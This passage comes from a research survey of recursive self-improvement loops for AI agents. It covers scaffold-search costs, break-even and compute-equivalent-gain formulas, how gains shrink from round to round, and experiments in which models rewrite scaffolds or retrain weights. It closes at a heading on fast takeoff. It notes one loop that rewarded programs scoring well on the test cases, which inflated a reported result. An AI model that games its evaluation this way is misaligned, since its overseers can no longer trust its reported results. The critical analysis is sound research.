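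This is evidence against compounding in ADAS, because a designer that does as well without its earlier work isn't building on it. But the models are old, and the designer's prompt included the whole archive, useful or not. Meta-Harness used a newer designer that chose what to read, and it did beat independent designs.

Cost also weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's evidence for self-editing, because the full system cost \$12,000 more to run than the version with a fixed editor. The fixed-editor version might not have caught up even with the same budget, since its gains had tapered off, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a run at equal cost.

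The cost of updating the weights is harder to compare. GEPA did better than GRPO with fewer rollouts, but rollout counts don't measure price, and training needs additional computing to change the weights. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind various improvements typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, that would be less than \$500,000 and \$5,000, respectively. An expensive scaffold search can therefore cost as much as a modest amount of further training.

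### Paying once and paying on every use

The cost of a search is paid once, but a scaffold that makes more calls adds to the cost of every later task. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* combines the two by asking how many uses it takes before the new agent costs less per correct answer. If the search cost $C_0$, the old agent costs $c_{\text{old}}$ per task and is right with probability $a_{\text{old}}$, and the new one has $c_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$, the break-even number of tasks is

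$$n=\frac{C_0}{\dfrac{a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}}\,c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the shop's \$180 search raises the share of bugs fixed from 60% to 72% and the cost per attempt from 8 to 9 cents. Then $n$ is 180/(0.096 − 0.09), or 30,000 bugs. If the new agent costs 10 cents per attempt, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself.

In the experiments, the designed agents cost more per question than the starting ones. The search paid for itself on two of the four benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the designer did not use its earlier designs. In every other case, it would not have paid for itself at any scale.

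This calculation includes only the token cost of a wrong answer. An unfixed bug might also cost the shop \$50 of an engineer's time. The new agent fixes 12 more bugs per hundred, which saves about \$6 per bug attempted, so the search would pay for itself after about 30 bugs. The break-even point depends much more on the value of a correct answer than on the price of tokens.

An agent's average cost can also mislead, because a bug-fixer that gives up early on hard bugs will look cheap. *SelfSearch* therefore adds a cost comparison limited to tasks that both the old and new agents solve. Its cost figures exclude the search itself and cover only later use. AIDE² handled running costs through its fixed dollar budgets instead.

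### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing improvements made after training. If a model trained with compute $C$ gets a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to get the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

A prompt with a gain of 5 on some benchmark thus raises the score as much as five times the training compute would. They didn't run experiments of their own, but worked out gains from other papers' results. These examples are from 2023 or earlier, and people designed all of the methods:

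| Method | Gain on its best benchmarks | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |

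The LATS figure comes from a programming test on which GPT-3.5 inside the scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and the scaffold made up for that difference only by using about 80 times as much compute on every task.

These figures don't apply to current models. Davidson and colleagues avoid applying them to larger models, because the benefit of an improvement can grow or shrink with model size. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning on more recent models. Many current models also reason without being told to.

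The conversion into compute can also be very fragile. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. The 15-point figure comes from only two models. If tenfold compute had added 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. A large estimate can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test, rather than that the improvement is very useful.

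The measure doesn't work for most agent scaffolds. A bare model can't open the shop's files no matter how much it is trained, so no value of $C'$ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. They also expect diminishing returns from combining methods, so multiplying the separate gains would badly overstate the total.

Arguments about very fast AI progress have drawn on this work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows more than tenfold a year. Citing Davidson and colleagues, it raises the figure to more than thirtyfold to account for improvements made after training. But Davidson and colleagues measured only the size of individual gains, and they list how quickly new ones arrive among the questions for future research.

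## How gains change from round to round

Whether a loop could lead to runaway improvement depends more on how each gain compares with the one before than on the size of any one gain. Small gains that never shrink eventually add up to more than large gains that halve every round.

### A fixed ratio between gains

Suppose the first round of a loop gains $g$, and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the round before. After $n$ rounds, the total is

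$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots+gr^{n-1}=g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is below 1, the total can never exceed $g/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1 or more, it has no limit (at exactly 1, it is simply $ng$). Here are the totals for a first gain of 10 units, on some scale that has no maximum:

| Ratio $r$ | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
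| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159 | 573 | none |

If each round gains half as much as the one before, the first round provides half of the loop's total possible gain. If each round gains 90% as much as the one before, the total approaches ten times the first gain, and the loop needs 22 rounds to reach 90% of that limit.

Whether each round's gain is 0.9 or 1.1 times the previous one makes an enormous difference in the long run but is hard to detect over a few rounds. If the first gain is 10, the totals after five rounds are 41 and 61, and a noisy evaluator could easily hide or create a difference of that size.

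Gains can shrink towards zero without the total approaching a limit. If round $t$ gains $10/t$ units, the total eventually passes any number, but it grows very slowly. It is about 52 units after 100 rounds and 98 after 10,000, so in practice such a loop has stalled.

Progress can speed up over time even as the gain per round shrinks, if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes $q$ times as long as the last, the pace of progress changes by a factor of $r/q$ per round. With $r=0.9$ and $q=0.8$, progress speeds up by an eighth every round, although the total still can't pass ten times the first gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a related point about research in general, citing Bloom and colleagues' finding that each improvement takes more and more research effort across many industries. It notes that progress can still accelerate if enough people work in parallel and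 share their results.

### Why percentages flatten

Researchers report results for nearly all the loops in this field as the share of tasks solved. That share can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink, even if the improver keeps getting better.

One correction is to measure gains in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of tasks solved. At 50%, the odds of success are 1 to 1, and at 60% they are 1.5 to 1. At 90%, they are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. On this scale, going from 90% to 93% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 60%.

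Imagine that the online shop's bug-fixer starts at 50% and every round multiplies its odds by 1.5:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 60.0% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Gain in points | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that the loop was running out of ideas. In log-odds, its ratio is exactly 1.

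Some curves flatten even when gains are measured in log-odds. SICA, the early self-editing agent, scored 17% at the start, 38% in round 4, 47% in round 9 and 53% in round 14. Its gains of 21, 9 and 6 points equal 1.10, 0.37 and 0.24 in log-odds, so it slowed down long before the 100% limit could have mattered. With only 50 tasks, though, chance alone could cause swings about as large as the last two gains.

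Log-odds also have problems near the top of the scale. On a list of 50 bugs, going from 90% to 93% means fixing only one or two more. If some tasks are faulty and impossible to solve, the real maximum is below 100%, and log-odds correct too little for the ceiling.

A fairer measure is the resources needed to reach a fixed score from a fixed starting point. *From Grind to Grasp* defines "recursive gain" similarly. A system has it if the successor it helped build needs less work to make another improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger improvement with the same resources.

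Costs follow the same arithmetic as gains. If the shop's first improvement costs \$180 and each comparable one after it costs half as much as the last, the total stays below \$360 no matter how many improvements the shop makes. If each one instead costs 1.5 times as much as the last, the first ten cost about \$20,400 in total.

AIDE47 and the evolved hyperagents look better by this measure than by their final scores. AIDE47 got about as far as its original in half the rounds, and the evolved hyperagents got about as far as theirs in a quarter. These gains are large, but each is a single step, and *From Grind to Grasp* counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

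### The saturation theorem

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove that an agent revising its own work must slow down if its quality has a ceiling. Let $V(z)$ be the quality of a draft $z$, and suppose that round $t$ raises expected quality by at least a positive amount $\eta_t$. If no draft can be better than $B$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t\le B-V(z_0)$$

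where $z_0$ is the first draft. The proof is short, because the gains can't add up to more than the room available. If the shop's agent starts at a quality of 0.6 and the maximum is 1, at most eight rounds can gain 0.05 or more, however long the loop runs.

The theorem does not determine when those eight rounds occur. They could all come after a hundred rounds of tiny gains, so a loop under a fixed ceiling can speed up for a while before it slows down.

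An agent with a given model, tools and instructions can reach only certain edits, and its ceiling is the best draft those edits can produce. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore argue that an agent can escape diminishing returns only if its set of reachable edits keeps growing. Even then, the new edits might bring smaller and smaller gains. They write that escape requires gains to stay above some fixed floor, but this is slightly too strong, because gains of $10/t$ eventually fall below any positive floor and their sum still passes every ceiling.

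A new scaffold could enlarge the set without any change to the weights. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds, so it can now check patches that it couldn't check before. They derive what they call a frozen-weight ceiling from two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can expand what the agent can reach while its weights stay the same.
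- For any given weights, there is a maximum quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

If both hold, a loop with fixed weights may improve quickly for some time but must level off, and only a change to the model's weights or architecture can raise the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as the model, because companies mostly schedule new safety assessments around training.

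The paper verifies its algebra with Lean, a proof-checking program, but acknowledges that Lean can't check whether the assumptions fit real agents. The second assumption, that performance has a ceiling, is hard to test. It is trivially true of any score capped at 100%, and for anything else nobody knows how to measure the ceiling. The ceiling is also less clear if the scaffold can search the web or call a stronger model, since it then depends on what the agent can find outside its own weights.

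The same paper argues that running several agents each round and keeping the best answer reaches the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. This is true of the ceiling as the paper defines it, the highest quality reached on any task, but not of an average over many tasks. If one agent can fix only the discount bug and another only the shipping bug, picking the right answer each time fixes both, so the average is higher than either agent would reach alone.

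### Four rounds of revision

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. The agent revised its answers, but its scaffold stayed the same, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about loops that rewrite scaffolds. The agent ran on either Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, it received nothing from its last attempt, only its last patch, or both the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. Each task was run five times for each model and feedback condition, for a total of 1,650 runs.

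The quality of a patch was the share of the target tests that it passed. The table gives the average gain over all tasks in each round after the first. It also gives the share of attempts that improved, counting only attempts with room for improvement:

| Model | Measure | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Average gain | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Haiku | Share that improved | 16% | 7% | 9% |
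| Sonnet | Average gain | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Sonnet | Share that improved | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Sonnet's average gains fit the ratio model well, with ratios of 0.44 and 0.43. If later gains kept shrinking at that rate, all later rounds together would add only about 0.02. Haiku's ratios are 0.37 and 0.92. If its later gains followed the first ratio, they would also add about 0.02, but if they followed the second, they would add 0.36. Three gains per model are too few to tell whether a loop has nearly stopped improving or could still improve a lot.

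The averages also exaggerate the slowdown. The program stopped calling the model once a task passed and recorded a gain of zero for each remaining round, so the more tasks Sonnet solved, the more zeros went into its average. Between rounds 2 and 4, the average gain fell by four-fifths, while the share of improvements among attempts that could still improve fell by about half. Some of that smaller decline probably occurred because the tasks still unsolved were the hard ones.

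The same paper also covers ordinary work at a software company, using 401 sessions in which developers worked with AI. Each change to the code tended to be about 0.77 times the size of the last. In 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, the factor was 0.86 and the curve had the same shape, because people also begin with big changes and end with polishing. Shrinking changes therefore need not come from a limit on what the AI can reach. The comparison counts lines of code, so it doesn't show how fast quality rose in either group.

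Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that could separate these explanations. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each scaffold would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after passing. If their hypothesis is right, each step that adds new abilities should let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts, and only the last scaffold should be able to raise its own limit during a run.

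### The scaffold loops side by side

The evidence from loops that change scaffolds is harder to compare, because they differ in what they count as a round and how much each round costs:

| System | Rounds | Where the gains came | Control on effort | Did the improver change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, one coding search | About 20 in a typical search | Two rounds of losses, then a best result in round 7 | On a separate classification task, same number of tests as a memoryless control | No |
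| Agentic Harness Engineering | 10 | 7.3 points over the run | Two attempts at every task each round | No |
| SICA | 15 | 21 points by round 4, 15 more by round 14 | Five-minute limit per task | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 30 points over the run, against 19 with a fixed editor | Full system cost about twice as much as the fixed-editor version | In part |
| STOP | At least 10 | Average rose in each of the first three rounds | Equal budgets in the swap test | Yes |
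| Hyperagents, on grading | 50 to 200 | 63% after 50 rounds, 64% after 200 | Same number of new agents, though spending may have differed | Yes |
| AIDE² | 100 | Seven record versions, with AIDE47 ahead of AIDE85 on machine-learning tasks | Fixed dollar budget for every agent | Not in the main run |

None of these systems clearly shows gains that grow from round to round. SICA's gains slowed early, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine's when its editor was held fixed. According to *ReSI* (2026), each round of AIDE² edited the agent produced by the last accepted rewrite, so later versions built on earlier ones, but AIDE85 gained no more than AIDE47.

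Hyperagents provides the best evidence that gains can continue, because the skill of its evolved modifiers transferred to a new subject. Letting the modifier edit itself also improved results on a simulated robot reward design task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, found no controlled comparison of this kind in physical systems and treats the simulated task as the closest available evidence.

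Most of the gain on grading came quickly, from a starting agent that scored zero. The run that began with a good hand-built grader is more informative because it made real progress in a range where percentages aren't misleading. But it gained only four points in 200 rounds, and the final score doesn't show whether the second hundred rounds gained as much as the first hundred.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a clearer series of round-by-round gains from ECG-RSI, a system that changes more than its scaffold. Its loop revises data and the training pipeline. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores on three of the seven fell in the last round. The second gain was 0.23 times the first and the third was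 0.13 times the second, so this loop's gains shrank even though it could retrain a model.

Other loops in their survey got worse in later rounds. DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and a third cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. On a benchmark of searches for better training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a worse one. The simple ratio model can't describe such loops because it assumes that every round produces a gain.

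### Different causes, one curve

Even a loop that improves nothing can produce a flattening curve that looks just like early success followed by diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system and the loop accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far. On average, the loop accepts 2.9 of the first 25 proposals, 4.2 of the first 99, and 6.5 of the first 1,000. If chance typically moves a score by 7 points, the best score will rise by about 11 points over the first 9 proposals and by another 7 over the next 90.

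AIDE² produced seven record versions in 100 steps. A loop with no real improvement would produce about four by chance, so the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. AIDE²'s gains on benchmarks not used in the search are much better evidence.

Even accurate scores leave open the main question of whether the improver is getting better. In a normal run, the agent and its improver change together, so each improver works only on the current agent. Gains could shrink because the improver has stopped getting better, or because it is still getting better but the agent has become much harder to improve. Gains could also grow because an unchanged improver has reached an agent with obvious faults.

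Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later gain is eight times larger even though the two improvers are equally good. Only a swap test would show that the improvers are equal. Matching the agents by score wouldn't, because both start at zero.

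Few researchers run that test. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement, 90 of which describe their own systems that way. Of those 90, only 10 report both the score that guided the loop and an independent score for the same rounds. Sixty-six report a single run or don't give the number of runs. Twenty-six claim to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of these include some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets.

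The broader counts are somewhat uncertain because an AI assistant did most of the coding. It disagreed with a human coder 177 times on a sample of the studies, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The counts of improver comparisons are more reliable because a person coded them independently. But the definition of an identical start may be too strict. Chen and colleagues reject the Hyperagents transfer test because the evolved agent and modifier moved to the new subject together, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved modifier on the original agent.

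One of the four is MetaRSI, which Chen and colleagues describe as changing data and training pipelines. They made two copies of the same system and used the original improver on one and an updated version on the other. With equal budgets, the first copy gained 4.9 points and the second gained 7.2, which is good evidence that the improver got better once.

A few studies have begun the series of swap tests needed to show that gains compound. In one such series, STOP's average rose over its first three rounds. Another study in the audit ran the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 on the same starting agent and found that the later ones did better, but it didn't state that their budgets were equal. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, also concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that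 existing studies don't establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

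## What depends on the underlying model

In these loops, a base model can write changes to a scaffold and do tasks inside the changed scaffold. A stronger model might be better at only one of these jobs, so whether it writes better changes is a separate question from whether it gains more from the changes it gets.

Self-improvement compounds only if more capable systems write better changes. Otherwise, an agent can improve every round without getting any better at improving itself. The same condition applies to a slower cycle in which good scaffolds help people build better models, and those models write the next scaffolds.

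### Separating the writer from the user

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two jobs separately, using seven models. An agent attempts a batch of tasks, a writer reads the logs and updates the scaffold, and the agent attempts the next batch with the new version. The writer mostly edits skills, written procedures the agent can load when it needs them. On one of the three benchmarks, it can also edit the prompt and the memory. Every writer gets the same instructions and budget.

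If $r(f,s)$ is the score of agent $f$ in scaffold $s$, the gain from pairing that agent with writer $e$ is

$$\Delta(f,e)=r(f,s_e)-r(f,s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting scaffold and $s_e$ is the one that $e$ wrote from the agent's logs. A writer's result is its average gain over three fixed agents. An agent's result is its best gain with any of three fixed writers.

The models that wrote the skills differed by at most 3.1 points on each benchmark, and stronger models didn't consistently write better skills. Qwen3-235B's skills produced the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified (8.2 points) but the smallest on MCP-Atlas, a test of using real online tools (0.6 points). The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench, which covers procedures from many fields, with a gain of 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, these two models wrote essentially the same procedure,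 and either version was enough to make the agent add a filter it had left out.

The 3.1-point range is fairly large relative to the gains, which ran only from 0.6 to 8.2 points. The experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for strong writers. The SkillsBench percentages are consistent with a set of 86 tasks, so the small model's lead over Opus comes to about four successes in 258 attempts. Lin and colleagues also score each task before the writer sees its log, then average over the whole run. This stops the writer from studying the test in advance, but it narrows the gaps between writers because the average includes early tasks, when no writer had changed much.

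The agents differed far more in how much they gained. Each cell gives the pass rate in the starting scaffold, then the pass rate with the writer that helped that agent most:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% to 76.8% | 61.0% to 64.6% | 25.6% to 31.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% to 76.0% | 54.0% to 57.2% | 24.4% to 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% to 68.4% | 42.4% to 46.0% | 5.8% to 20.9% |
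| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% to 42.0% | 28.0% to 35.0% | 0.0% to 7.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% to 40.0% | 25.0% to 29.3% | 4.7% to 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% to 8.0% | 3.6% to 4.6% | 0.0% to 5.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. Strong models have less room to improve, and weak ones often fail to use the advice. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. According to an AI judge, Qwen3-32B followed the skills it loaded 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. In one case, Qwen3-32B treated a procedure as a finished script and gave up when the first step failed, although the procedure listed alternatives.

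The weakest model's gains look small partly because they are measured in percentage points, though. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B improved from 3.6% to 8.0%, which multiplied its odds of success by 2.3, close to the 2.6 for Qwen3-235B. The odds for the three Claude models rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Measured by odds, the benefit on that benchmark mostly falls as models get stronger.

Strong models may gain more from other kinds of edits. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that six frontier models each improved their own scaffold on TerminalBench 2.1 and gained 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though GPT-5.6 Sol started at 83.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 84.5%. Each model proposed and judged its own edits, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from writing better edits and how much from using them better. Gains also depend on the benchmark. With Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues raised GLM-5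 from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, while the same model gained 9 to 14 points on TerminalBench-2.

### When a better writer does help

Other experiments suggest that the writer's strength matters. In STOP, the average improver got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that carry out small research projects, such as testing a trading strategy on past prices. The proposer writes a plan that divides the work among several copies of the model.

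Qwen3.6-27B did the work in every setup, and a stronger proposer found good plans much earlier. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both judge and proposer. But for 11 of the 12 projects, Qwen3.6-27B in all three roles still found a plan that led to better results than working without one, according to every outside judgment. That count is generous, because a project needed only one such win in 20 rounds to be included. Even so, the stronger proposer's main advantage was speed, as it was for AIDE47 and the evolved hyperagents.

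Upgrades don't always bring even that advantage. *BOOMerang* (2026) describes a loop in which agents turn a computer chip's design into a program that simulates the chip. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with later versions of Opus 4 or with Claude Fable 5 raised the cost without significantly improving the gain per round. Switching to Opus 5.5 did speed up progress. The loop was also changing during this time, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a model may have to pass some threshold before the loop benefits.

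These findings may be compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. The writer models in that work added written advice, and the advice needed was often fairly obvious from the log. A small model can notice a missing filter as well as a large one can. STOP's proposer had to invent a search method and write code that ran, which GPT-3.5 often failed to do. A stronger writer should help more when good changes are hard to think of or carry out. If so, improvements from a loop that only collects advice are unlikely to compound, however capable its writer becomes.

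The work is harder still if the improver also plans the search. *FreeEvolve* (2026) lets the improver plan instead of giving it a fixed loop. The resulting scaffolds raised held-out scores by 13.6 points on average, and the method beat expert-designed loops on three of four benchmarks. Without a fixed loop, a weak planner could more easily waste the whole budget on bad ideas, so the model's strength probably matters more here than it does for writing skills.

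### When the base model is replaced

Companies replace their models every few months, and a scaffold that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Suppose the online shop switches to a better model. A tool that lists the project's files will probably still help. An instruction to reproduce a bug before fixing it adds nothing if the new model already does that. A compulsory second review may do harm by taking up time the new model could have used for the repair.

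The evidence that improvements transfer between models is mixed. *SelfSearch* moved four evolved agents to models from another company, without changing their code, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, one agent raised the success rate from 81.7% to 83.3% and another raised it to 85.0%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the remaining two raised it from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%. All four improved, but the percentages are consistent with 120 attempts, so each gain is only two to five extra successes. VeRO's designs beat the starting agent in only 12 of 22 such transfer trials.

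Training can absorb other gains. People once had to ask models to reason step by step, but many current models do it unprompted. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) argues that the pipelines people now build to organize an agent's logs and edits mainly make up for weaknesses in current models, and predicts that training will absorb these too. A new model starts with the gains that training has absorbed, so adding the gains from better scaffolds to the gains from better models would count some gains twice and overstate total progress.

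Some scaffolds end up hindering the model. The SICA loop, for example, added reasoning steps that seem to have interrupted a model already trained to reason. Developers also revise their own prompts when models change. Anthropic published a prompting guide for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, and a separate article covers new rules for supplying context to Claude 5 models (both linked in Willison, 2026).

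Lilian Weng, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, surveyed this work in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026). NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement* quotes her view that even if models eventually internalize many scaffold improvements, people will still need to specify goals and context. That seems right. A model can learn to run tests first, but it can't learn from general training that a particular shop keeps refunds in a separate database, or that the owner would rather have a slow website than a wrong total. Such facts will stay useful, but they seem unlikely to make improvements compound, because supplying them doesn't make the next improvement easier to find. Weng says it is hard to forecast how much recursive self-improvement will rely on scaffolds.

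### Training the weights after the scaffold stalls

If fixed weights limit what any scaffold can achieve, a loop that also trains the weights should be able to go further. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, built such a loop at the company Hexo Labs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edits the scaffold of GPT-OSS-120B until the gains stall, then switches to reinforcement learning, which trains a small set of added weights. Higher scores are better on all three tasks:

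| Task | Starting scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criminal charge in a Chinese legal case | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a step in predicting protein structure | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing values in data on gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

A frozen-weight ceiling would produce this pattern. The protein code is the best example, because scaffold changes barely made it faster, while training then cut its running time by 92%. But a search can stall long before it reaches any ceiling. On the gene data, the gain after training came from two lines of code that round the restored values to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues stress that the scaffold search never tried this. Nothing prevented it, and a person could have added those lines without changing the weights.

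The combined method also received more optimization in this comparison, because training began where the scaffold search had stopped. Hebbar and colleagues don't test what more scaffold search would have achieved for the same money, or what training alone would have achieved. A worse problem is that the legal result of 70.1% is not a held-out score, because the loop ran the model's programs on the test cases during training and rewarded those that scored well.

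Sonnet stayed the same throughout, and the trained model never took over its job. SIA therefore shows one model improving another in two ways, but it doesn't show that the improved model would be better at making such improvements.

### Training a model on its own teamwork

The method of Lee, Xu and colleagues does give the trained model the improver's job. They call it Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, or MASS. One cycle goes like this:

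1. Qwen3.6-27B searches for a good plan for each project. It writes the plans, carries them out and judges the results.
2. It carries out the best plan for each project 18 times and ranks the results.
3. Training adjusts the model to imitate the best 15 attempts, with the plan removed from the lead agent's instructions. The model thus has to learn to organize the work without being told how.
4. The trained model takes over all three roles, and the cycle starts again.

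The training data came from eight projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics. Absorption is clear from the attempts made without a plan. The original model successfully handed work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 48 after one training cycle and 87 after two.

Some of the advantage was available without training, because the original model could already organize a team and mostly needed an instruction to do so. After one training cycle, the model's work beat the original's in 62.4% of comparisons when neither had a plan, but in only 53.5% when both received the same general instruction to organize a team.

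Lee and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on the first question, whether a better model writes better changes. They compared the original model with the model after one cycle, and averaged the results over 12 projects and 11 rounds of search:

| Comparison | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Trained model with its own plans against original with its own plans | 80% |
| Original with the trained model's plans against original with its own | 64% |
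| Trained model against original, both with the trained model's plans | 71% |

The second row uses the same worker and changes only the source of the plans, so the trained model seems to have become better at writing them. However, it had trained on eight of these 12 projects, which may explain the better plans, and the average doesn't show how it did on the other four. Judging by the third row, training seems to have improved the model's own work at least as much as its planning.

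The first row is relevant to the ceiling because both models had scaffolds and the trained one did better. But these are averages over a search, and the ceiling is the best result each model could reach. The trained model without a plan won only 17.3% of comparisons with the top-ranked attempts of the original model using its best plans. Selection favored those attempts, but one cycle of training still hadn't lifted the trained model on its own above what the original model could do in a good scaffold.

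### What two cycles can't show

The headline result of MASS is that, after two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four public research benchmarks. The full scores are less impressive:

| Benchmark | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
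| DSBench (human best is 1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The first four are the research benchmarks. On DSBench, the score rose by about 2%, so most of the gain per token must have come from shorter output. On MLR-Bench, the model finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, but the average score of a finished paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The pattern was the same on AstaBench. Finishing more often is useful, but it isn't the same as doing better research. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell by one or two points.

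On three projects that the model never trained on, the measured gain was larger in the second cycle than in the first, but chance could easily account for the difference if both comparisons used a similar number of pairs of attempts. The model after one cycle won 53.9% of comparisons with the original, and the model after two won 60.8% of comparisons with its predecessor. The first figure comes from 30 pairs, so its standard error is about 9 points. It also depends on one project, since the trained model lost slightly more often than it won on the other two. The model's judging improved more in the first cycle, when its agreement with outside AI judges rose from 73% to 91%, than in the second, when it rose only to 93%.

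The later models also found successful plans sooner, but a plan always counted as successful if it beat the original model working without one. A model that is better at the task will meet that fixed standard sooner even if its plans are no better. *From Grind to Grasp* warns that a given level of performance can become easier to reach while a further improvement of the same size remains just as hard. Two cycles also give only two gains and one ratio between them, which can't show whether that ratio will last.

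A longer run shows that an early trend can mislead. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B in a loop that updates its weights and tested it on competition mathematics. The average score rose by 4.5 points in the first ten steps, 16.7 in the next ten and 23.8 in the ten after that, reaching 66.4%. But twenty steps later, the score was 65.2%, and the model was writing about a quarter more text per answer.

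## What the results say about fast takeoff

How much these loops can show about fast takeoff depends on what each theory of takeoff predicts for them. The main theories date from 2008 to 2018, before any of the loops existed, so they can't have been fitted to the results. But they were written with quite different machines in mind, and on some points they make no prediction about a language model that edits its own scaffold.

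### Peter out or explode

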